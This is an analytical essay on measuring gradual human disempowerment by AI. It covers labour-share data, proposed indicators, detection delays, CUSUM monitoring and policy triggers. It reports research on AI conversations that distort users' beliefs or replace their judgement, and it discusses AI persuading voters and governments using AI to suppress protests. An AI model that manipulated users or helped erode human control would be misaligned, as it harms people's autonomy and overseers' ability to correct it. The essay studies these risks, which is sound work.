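Workers' share of income in businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of American output, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put employees' pay and benefits across the whole economy at 49.6% of gross domestic income. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less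 than half. Corporate profits reached a record share at the same time, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

The two percentages differ partly because the Commerce Department's includes only employees, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts the self-employed. The bureau can't observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work, so it assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If a translation agency dismisses a translator and buys the same work from her as a freelancer, the Commerce Department's share falls even if she earns as much as before, while the bureau's share hardly changes.

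The cost of replacing worn-out equipment is another complication, and it matters more during a boom in data centres. Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers receive 53, replacing equipment takes 17 and owners keep 30. Firms then buy computer chips that soon become obsolete. Output rises to 106 and replacement costs to 23, while workers and owners receive the same as before. The labour share falls from 53% to 50%, although nobody has gained at workers' expense. After subtracting replacement costs, workers' share is 64% in both cases.

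Revisions can be as large as the changes that make the news. GDN Online reported a share of 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered it to 52.8%. The Bureau must have raised that figure since, because it described the third quarter's 53.0% as the lowest on record. Its current figures for costs and prices imply about 53.4% for the second quarter. That revision of about 0.6 points is larger than the 0.4-point fall from the second quarter to the third.

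### Why the fall can't simply be put down to AI

The bureau's figures also show which components moved over the past year. The labour share rises with hourly pay, and falls when each hour produces more or when businesses charge more for their output. To a close approximation, from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026,

change in labour share = pay growth − productivity growth − price growth
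= 4.5 − 2.1 − 4.1 = −1.7%

This lowered the share from about 53.9% to 53.0%. In 2025 as a whole, prices rose by only 2.4%. If prices had risen at that rate, with the same pay and productivity growth, the share would have been almost unchanged.

The calculation doesn't prove that inflation was the cause, because employers would probably have given smaller raises if prices had been more stable. But if AI were lowering the share by letting firms produce more with fewer people, productivity should have grown faster. It grew by 2.1%, slightly less than in 2025 and close to its average since 1947. AI could still have affected pay or profits in other ways, such as by weakening workers' position in wage negotiations.

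The decline also began long before ChatGPT. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that the labor share stayed between 60 and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000, and the bureau's figures imply roughly 56.5% for 2017. About two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, though revisions to the data make this comparison approximate.

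GDN Online names weaker trade unions and globalization as causes of the labor share's long decline, and econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* adds the tax code and financial markets. To estimate AI's contribution, researchers would need to know how the share would have moved given these influences but without AI. With a single national series and no comparison group, they can only assume that some earlier trend would have continued. Assuming a decline of 0.3 percentage points a year instead of 0.5 would add 0.8 points to AI's estimated effect over four years.

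Kulveit and colleagues write that the American labour share has stayed remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. They use different data from the official measure, which began to fall about 25 years ago. If political influence depended closely on labour income, Americans should already have lost a noticeable amount of influence for reasons that have little to do with AI.

A fall in the labour share could be a false alarm even if AI certainly caused it. If every citizen owned an equal stake in the companies that used AI, the share could drop while people kept their incomes and their votes. The share could also hold steady while most workers lost their bargaining power, because the salaries of executives and AI researchers count as labour income, and very high pay for a few thousand people could keep the total up.

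### The other proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference point. The table lists the main measures they propose besides the labour share, with examples of how each could mislead.

| Indicator | Available data | What else could move it | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national output | AI companies' sales, but no official category | Prices of chips and AI services | People direct all the AI work that firms buy | AI becomes so cheap that its share stays small |
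| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Occasional surveys of executives | Changes in what firms call a decision | AI chooses between options that managers consider equally good | Managers approve whatever AI recommends |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Payment records, which rarely show who decided | Inflation and growth in online trade | Software pays routine bills within a fixed budget | Staff approve every purchase without reading it |
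| Human-made share of popular culture | Platform labels and unreliable detection software | Better detection or new labelling rules | AI translates human authors for new readers | People publish AI-written work under their own names |
| Close relationships with AI | Surveys and chatbot companies' records | Loneliness, or more willingness to admit it | Users play a romantic role in a game | People follow AI advice without feeling attached to it |
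| Complexity of laws | Published legal texts | New subjects to regulate | A long law on aircraft safety | A short law that leaves the details to an AI system |
| AI in courts, policymaking and security | Scattered disclosures and purchasing records | New disclosure rules | Court clerks use AI to transcribe hearings | Secret use by police or intelligence agencies |
| Effect of voters' wishes on policy | Opinion polls and records of government decisions | A change of ruling party, or a crisis | A court blocks several popular measures | AI persuades voters to want existing policy |

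Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, which can rise without any loss of human control. Those based on spending or the monetary value of output can also badly understate AI's role. If AI does half of a country's bookkeeping at one-fiftieth of the human price, its share of spending on bookkeeping is 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%.

Counts of decisions have a similar problem, because it is easier to record that a person approved a decision than whether they used their own judgement. A better test might be to give managers a few deliberately bad recommendations and see how many they reject. A company could run this test internally, but nobody collects the results across an economy.

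The last indicator in the table comes closest to measuring influence. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with what people at different incomes wanted. Once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organized interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so the data can't easily separate their influence. Either way, the study is a reason not to assume that ordinary citizens fully controlled policy before AI.

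The invented figures below show how such a measure works. They give the share of proposals that a government adopts.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that 20% of citizens support | 25% | 38% |
| Proposals that 80% of citizens support | 55% | 41% |
| Extra chance of adoption per point of support | 0.50 points | 0.05 points |

If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the government adopts about 40% of proposals in each period, but public support has almost stopped mattering. A researcher who looked only at how often people got what they wanted would underestimate the change, because the government's decisions can also match public opinion by coincidence.

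This works only if people's opinions are partly independent of the government. If officials or companies used AI to persuade people to support decisions already taken, policy would seem more responsive to public opinion even as people lost influence. Researchers could partly guard against this by surveying the same people before and after a persuasion campaign, or by following groups that the campaign doesn't reach.

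### Loss of autonomy in conversations with AI

Direct measurement is most advanced for individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and submit text that doesn't express their view.

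Transcripts seldom show what users did afterwards, so the study mostly rates the *potential* for such harm. The most common kind of severe potential, distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users had Claude write whole series of romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, and a few later regretted it.

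Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for measures of autonomy, since people may like interactions that weaken their judgement.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data come from conversations that users chose to rate, so a change in who gave feedback could explain the trend. Suppose that 10% of personal conversations and 2% of work conversations have this potential. If personal conversations rise from 20% to 40% of those rated, the overall rate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, even though the rate within each kind stays the same. The researchers mention this possibility and don't attribute the trend to any particular model.

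The definition also deliberately excludes much of gradual disempowerment. A citizen who understands politics perfectly and votes according to her values isn't situationally disempowered, even if her government ignores every vote. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because he has GPS isn't either. The researchers suggest that situational and gradual disempowerment are connected, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. The conversation data aren't enough to test this, because they don't show what happens to the work or who profits from it.

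The automation rates in the Anthropic Economic Index measure delegation more broadly, but they don't distinguish important decisions from routine ones. Delegating a translation counts the same as delegating the choice of whom to hire. Repeated surveys could ask people which decisions they delegated, whether they could have reversed them and whether they ever did.

### No society without AI

Even with a good indicator, it would be hard to find a country unaffected by AI to use as a comparison. Chatbots are available in most of the world, and a country that kept them out would still trade with firms that use AI, import their films and software, and face foreign armies that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that give up the benefits of AI to lose power to states that don't. A country without chatbots could therefore also lose control over its future because of AI. Comparing other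 countries with it would cancel out the part of the effect they share, which is the same missing intercept problem that employment studies have.

There are also few countries, and their politics change together. A financial crisis or a wave of populism can weaken many democracies in the same years. Expert ratings of democracy exist for nearly every country, but a small shift could reflect a change in the experts' mood.

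Comparisons within countries are more promising. Suppose some local benefits offices let AI decide claims a year before others do. Researchers could compare how often appeals succeed at early and late adopters, and how often these offices change their rules after complaints. Selection would again be a problem, because overloaded offices might adopt AI first and already be worse at answering complaints. A government could solve this by using a lottery to set the order of adoption.

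Data centres offer a way to test the argument about taxes. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of them, gets much of its tax revenue from their owners. Researchers could compare counties like this with similar ones that narrowly missed getting a data centre, and estimate whether local spending becomes less responsive to residents' wishes. The comparison would resemble the Colombian study of oil royalties. But residents of these counties still vote, state law still constrains their officials, and the police are still human, so a null result would be weak evidence about a country where AI had replaced people in all these roles.

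Kulveit and colleagues recommend studying earlier technologies, which have a longer record than AI. Researchers could ask, for example, whether governments extended fewer rights once machines reduced their need for mass armies, although those governments still needed people for almost everything else.

Each of these comparisons tests the effect of replacing people in only one role. The fifth step of the argument implies that human influence collapses only when the economy, the state and culture all stop needing people. If so, every one of these studies could correctly find a small effect, and the combined effect could still be large.

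## Whether a warning could come in time

After AI first has an effect, data have to become available, the effect has to grow large enough to detect, researchers have to establish that AI caused it, and someone has to act. Nobody has monitored human influence in this way, so the research on jobs is the best guide to how long each step takes.

### Waiting for the data

Three of the main studies reached the public at very different speeds.

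| Study | Data through | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, American payrolls | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months |
| Tucker, American Census records | Mid-2025 | May 2026 | 11 months |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish registers | December 2024 | March 2026 | 15 months |

The slowest study makes the most convincing comparison, and the fastest covers the clients of a single payroll company.

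Official statistics involve a similar trade-off between speed and detail. Goldschlag reports that the Census records Tucker used come out about nine months after the period they describe. A large annual business survey is due to add questions about spending on AI, but in mid-2026 its newest figures were for 2023. Results from large surveys generally take a year or more to prepare after the answers come in, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American Economic Association Committee on Economic Statistics' summary of a January 2025 meeting of 40 economists and other experts. The Census Bureau's short biweekly survey takes about a month, but it has far fewer questions.

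### How long a gap takes to show

Once the data exist, the effect still has to stand out from the noise. In the payroll records, the gap in employment growth between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations reached 17.9 percentage points over 43 months, with a standard error of 3.6. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, so

gap needed = 2.8 × 3.6 ≈ 10 points
growth of the gap = 17.9 / 43 ≈ 0.42 points a month
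time to detection = 10 / 0.42 ≈ 24 months

Detection would take about 12 months if the gap grew twice as fast or if the standard error were half as large. The calculation assumes that the gap grows at a constant rate, that the standard error stays the same and that there was no earlier trend.

Twenty-four months after ChatGPT's release was November 2024. This roughly fits the February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who reported that their firm-adjusted decline became significant only in 2024. But that estimate comes from a different regression, and they worked out the date in hindsight. They first published their findings in August 2025, 33 months after the release.

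The gap also keeps growing while researchers wait for data and write up their results. The table shows how large it would be when the finding was published, at three growth rates.

| Growth of the gap (points a month) | Months to detection | Gap at publication, 2-month lag | Gap at publication, 15-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 24 | 11 points | 16 points |
| 0.84 | 12 | 12 points | 23 points |
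| 4.2 | 2.4 | 18 points | 73 points |

More precise estimates are the best way to shorten the delay when an effect builds slowly, because most of the delay then comes from noise. A fast-building effect can be detected with a few months of data, so publishing sooner helps far more than added precision. A study as slow as the Danish one would report the fastest decline in the table only after most of the jobs had gone.

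### Agreeing on the cause

In August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still called their findings descriptive. The same arithmetic shows why attribution takes longer than detection. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell to 9.1 points and its standard error rose to 5.3:

gap needed = 2.8 × 5.3 ≈ 14.8 points
growth of the gap = 9.1 / 43 ≈ 0.21 points a month
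time to detection = 14.8 / 0.21 ≈ 70 months

Seventy months from the release is September 2028. Even then, the estimate would account for only one of the rival explanations.

Economists disagree about what caused the decline. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet wrote that the patterns were "not early warnings of large-scale technological displacement" but the result of higher interest rates. Two analyses published on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's website in June 2026 also emphasize different causes. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's district (Arkansas and parts of six nearby states) to AI's effect on demand for workers. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* blames a general slump in hiring.

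Congress has started to act without agreement on the cause, but slowly. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address these effects. A bill that only requires better assessment would help establish the cause, but Congress would still have to pass a second law before any worker got help.

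### Checking every month

Researchers can shorten the delay by checking an indicator every month instead of waiting for the next study. But if they apply the usual 5% significance test to each month's figure, chance will produce a false alarm in 5% of months. If the figures are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

A better method is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control in factories. It adds up small signs of trouble that would be unremarkable on their own:

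Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)
Raise an alarm when Sₜ is greater than h

Here xₜ is how much the indicator worsened in month t compared with its normal behaviour, measured in standard deviations of its usual monthly movement. The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero in normal times. Researchers usually set it to half the change they want to detect. The alarm level h is how high the sum must rise to trigger an alarm. In this invented example, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

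| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

In the third month the sum is 0 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The sum passes the alarm level in the ninth month, although no single month's value reaches the usual cut-off of 1.96.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays true ones. This trade-off gets worse with more indicators, which matters because gradual disempowerment could show up in the economy, politics or culture. The figures below are averages for k = 0.5, from a standard approximation. The delay is for a lasting worsening of one standard deviation a month.

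| Alarm level h | Time between false alarms, one indicator | Time between false alarms, 50 indicators | Delay before a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 years | 7 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 19 months | 10 months |
| 7.9 | 1,400 years | 29 years | 16 months |

Watching 50 indicators instead of one, while keeping false alarms as rare, therefore means waiting about twice as long for a true alarm. In practice, false alarms would be more common than the table shows, because it assumes each month's noise is independent of the last, whereas bad months for employment tend to come in runs.

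A CUSUM also detects change without identifying its cause. Young people's relative employment in exposed jobs was falling at roughly the same pace before ChatGPT's release as after it, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the later decline would probably have gone off before the release.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard is the closest thing to a working monitor. At launch, it covered more than 730 occupations and 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million of the matched workers in November 2022. The lab warns that the dashboard measures only a correlation. The lab publishes trends but doesn't set a level that would trigger an alarm, so readers have to decide when a decline is serious.

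The dashboard's five-year window moves forward every month, and once the data reach November 2027, it will begin after ChatGPT's release. Unless the lab keeps a longer series, readers will then no longer be able to use the dashboard to compare young people's employment with its level before the release.

### Reasons to expect enough warning

AI's effects may appear in some groups long before they appear in the economy as a whole. The decline in employment among young workers barely shows in total employment, but it is visible when they are tracked separately. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats such groups as a leading indicator for everyone else, which makes sense only if the effect later spreads. The Lab found muted signs of a similar pattern in workers up to age 34, which could mean the effect is starting to spread. The original group growing older could also explain these signs, since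 someone who wasn't hired at 25 in 2023 is now 28.

Employment has also changed much more smoothly than AI's capabilities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a software engineering test rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. The employment shortfall among exposed young workers grew by an average of 0.47 points a month until July 2025 and by 0.36 points a month over the next eleven months. If firms continue to adjust staffing to new capabilities at this pace, monthly data should reveal a broader decline well before it is complete.

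Political institutions may change more slowly still. A government that wanted AI to replace its tax inspectors and police officers would have to buy the systems, change the law and lay people off. This would probably take years and leave public records. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-term studies, or methods like those used to forecast time series, might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Researchers would first need a clearer definition of disempowerment.

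### Reasons to expect too little

Past data are a poor guide if AI's effect depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of ten linked tasks and AI can do nine of them. Her employer still needs her for the tenth, and may even hire a second bookkeeper if the cheaper service attracts more clients. Once AI can do the tenth task, the employer no longer needs a bookkeeper. Even precise employment records from before that point would show no job losses. Kulveit and colleagues include among their open questions where such tipping points lie for human influence as a whole.

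The evidence could also get worse as AI spreads. When every occupation uses AI, comparisons between occupations miss more of its total effect. Goldschlag adds that the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is for managers to say which staffing changes AI caused. Private companies may also stop publishing their data when doing so no longer benefits them.

Governments may also fail to respond to a warning they have received. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a scenario set around 2049 to argue that visible crises would keep drawing governments into emergency relief while people's slow loss of economic importance went unaddressed. The scenario is not evidence, but governments have often put off dealing with slow problems such as underfunded pensions.

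The most serious possibility is that a warning comes after people have lost the means to act on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small decreases in control might go undetected until people have ceded authority. For example, an officer might still approve every target an AI system selects but no longer have the time or knowledge to question any of them. Payroll data would not reveal this change, because the army would still employ the officer.

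These objections are much stronger for political control than for jobs. Researchers noticed the decline among young workers within three years, even though nobody had set up a monitor for it. There is no comparable record of anyone detecting a loss of political influence to AI.

### What would make a loss irreversible

Any of these delays is too long if people lose every realistic way to recover before the warning arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats how much influence people have now and how likely they are to lose it for good as separate quantities. An indicator can measure only current influence, so whether people could recover has to be predicted from what they would still be able to do.

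Job losses don't by themselves make it impossible for a country to recover. A graduate who spends three years without suitable work may never catch up with older colleagues, but the country can still pay for training, change its taxes or elect a different government.

Econometric estimates can give a warning in time only if the point of no return comes well after the effects become measurable. This is plausible where people keep the skills and authority to take back the work. If a benefits office replaced its caseworkers with AI, it could probably rehire some of them two years later. After twenty years, few people would remember how to do the job. If recovery depends mainly on such skills, even a delay of four or five years might leave enough time.

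Econometrics would fail to warn us in time only if the point of no return came before the effects were measurable, or too soon afterwards to allow a response. Competition could bring this about. If countries that hold back on AI lose power to those that don't, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a country could be unable to reverse course alone, even if all its voters wanted to. Several countries might still manage it by agreement. Disempowerment would be harder to undo if a government had AI systems that could suppress protests without human police. A government could acquire such systems while employment was still high, so studies of jobs would give no warning of it.

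### Acting before the cause is clear

The more permanent the possible harm, the less certain people need to be before they act. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units, whether or not the danger turns out to be real, and prevents all of the harm. Two more years of research would settle the question. If the danger is real and people can still recover, waiting causes 20 units of harm, after which they pay for the precaution anyway. If they can't recover, waiting causes 100 units of harm. With p as the probability that the danger is real, acting now is cheaper on average when

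harm is reversible: 10 < p × (20 + 10), so p > 33%
harm is irreversible: 10 < p × 100, so p > 10%

Neither case requires the certainty economists normally want before they call an effect causal. But the calculation also depends on how well the precaution works. If it would prevent only 30% of the irreversible harm, acting is worthwhile only when p is above 33%. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI would often mean giving up benefits, that firms would have reasons to evade them, and that they would work poorly unless many countries adopted them.

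Policies that help regardless of the cause avoid some of this difficulty. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an article in the online magazine The Argument, recommends preparing unemployment insurance for any economic shock instead of designing help for particular occupations. It gives the hypothetical example of Congress subsidizing radiologists because of AI and then finding that they didn't need the subsidy.

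This is sensible advice for a wave of layoffs, but most young people who fail to get a first job can't claim these benefits. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* also points out that unemployment insurance is for temporary losses of income, not lasting changes in the economy's structure.

Governments could also decide in advance what would make them act, so that they don't have to argue about it during a crisis. Anthropic (2026) proposes such a plan for the United States, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

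| Unemployment | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance and training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who don't qualify for them, and rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes, with the details still open |

Unemployment is a familiar measure and is available every month, but a trigger based on it would come late for the effects that researchers have found. The missing jobs among young workers in the payroll sample amount to about 0.9% of all jobs. Even if everyone affected were looking for work, unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point, far less than the five points between the first two levels. An ordinary recession could raise unemployment by more. Anthropic recommends watching other signals too, including wages and the labour share,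 but doesn't tie a response to any particular level of them. Anthropic sells AI, so it would benefit from a high threshold for rules that slow AI's adoption.

Anthropic acknowledges in the plan that triggers can be slow. It notes that an existing programme, which extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, can start late, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. It also argues that its investment accounts have to begin before any disruption is visible, because the money needs time to grow. Some protections for human influence also have to begin that early. For example, an agency that wants to be able to take work back from AI has to keep training people to do it while the AI still seems to work well.

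A government could act earlier if it set a lower alarm level for less disruptive responses. With 50 indicators and h = 4, a false alarm every seven months would be tolerable if each one led only to an investigation, but far too frequent if each one stopped the government from using AI. For example, a government could commit to having officials recheck a random sample of benefit decisions whenever successful appeals fell sharply. A false alarm would take up some staff time. More disruptive measures, such as suspending the system, could wait for a higher alarm level or for the results of the investigation.

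### What better data could change

Goldschlag proposes eleven improvements to American statistics, and the most useful for speed involves the National Directory of New Hires. Employers have to report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. If the Census Bureau combined these reports with its existing employment records, it could follow hiring almost as it happened. If this cut the lag from nine months to one, a gap growing by 4.2 points a month would have reached 14 points by publication instead of 48.

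Another proposal would add occupations to the Census records that Tucker used. The bureau could take them from tax returns or collect them through state unemployment insurance systems, as Washington State has begun to do. Researchers could then check whether the decline among ADP's clients also appears nationally. The change might speed up detection less than hoped, because employment in each occupation would still show its ordinary ups and downs even in a complete count of workers.

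Attributing changes in employment to AI requires better data on who uses it. Goldschlag recommends matching AI companies' business customers to government employment records, under the privacy rules that already cover official statistics. The monthly survey of job openings could also ask firms whether they use AI and how many people they hired or let go because of it, but the answers would become less reliable over time. Meng and Chen want employment trackers to publish the hours workers in each occupation spend using AI. Their forecast of how soon official data could reveal an effect depends on assumptions about those hours, so they don't offer it as a prediction of when the question will be settled.

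Someone also has to look at the results regularly. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes how a planned federal research hub could collect data and run frequent analyses. Anthropic recommends a small government unit that would track AI in each sector and point out signals that should prompt a response. Either body could set alarm thresholds before seeing the data, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

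All eleven of Goldschlag's proposals are about businesses, workers and graduates, so adopting every one would still give the government no measure of political or cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how AI takes part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. Governments could start with records they already partly keep, such as which benefit decisions were made by a person and which public consultation submissions were written by AI. These records would be most valuable if they began now, because an agency that starts keeping them only after AI decides most of its claims will have no earlier figures for comparison.
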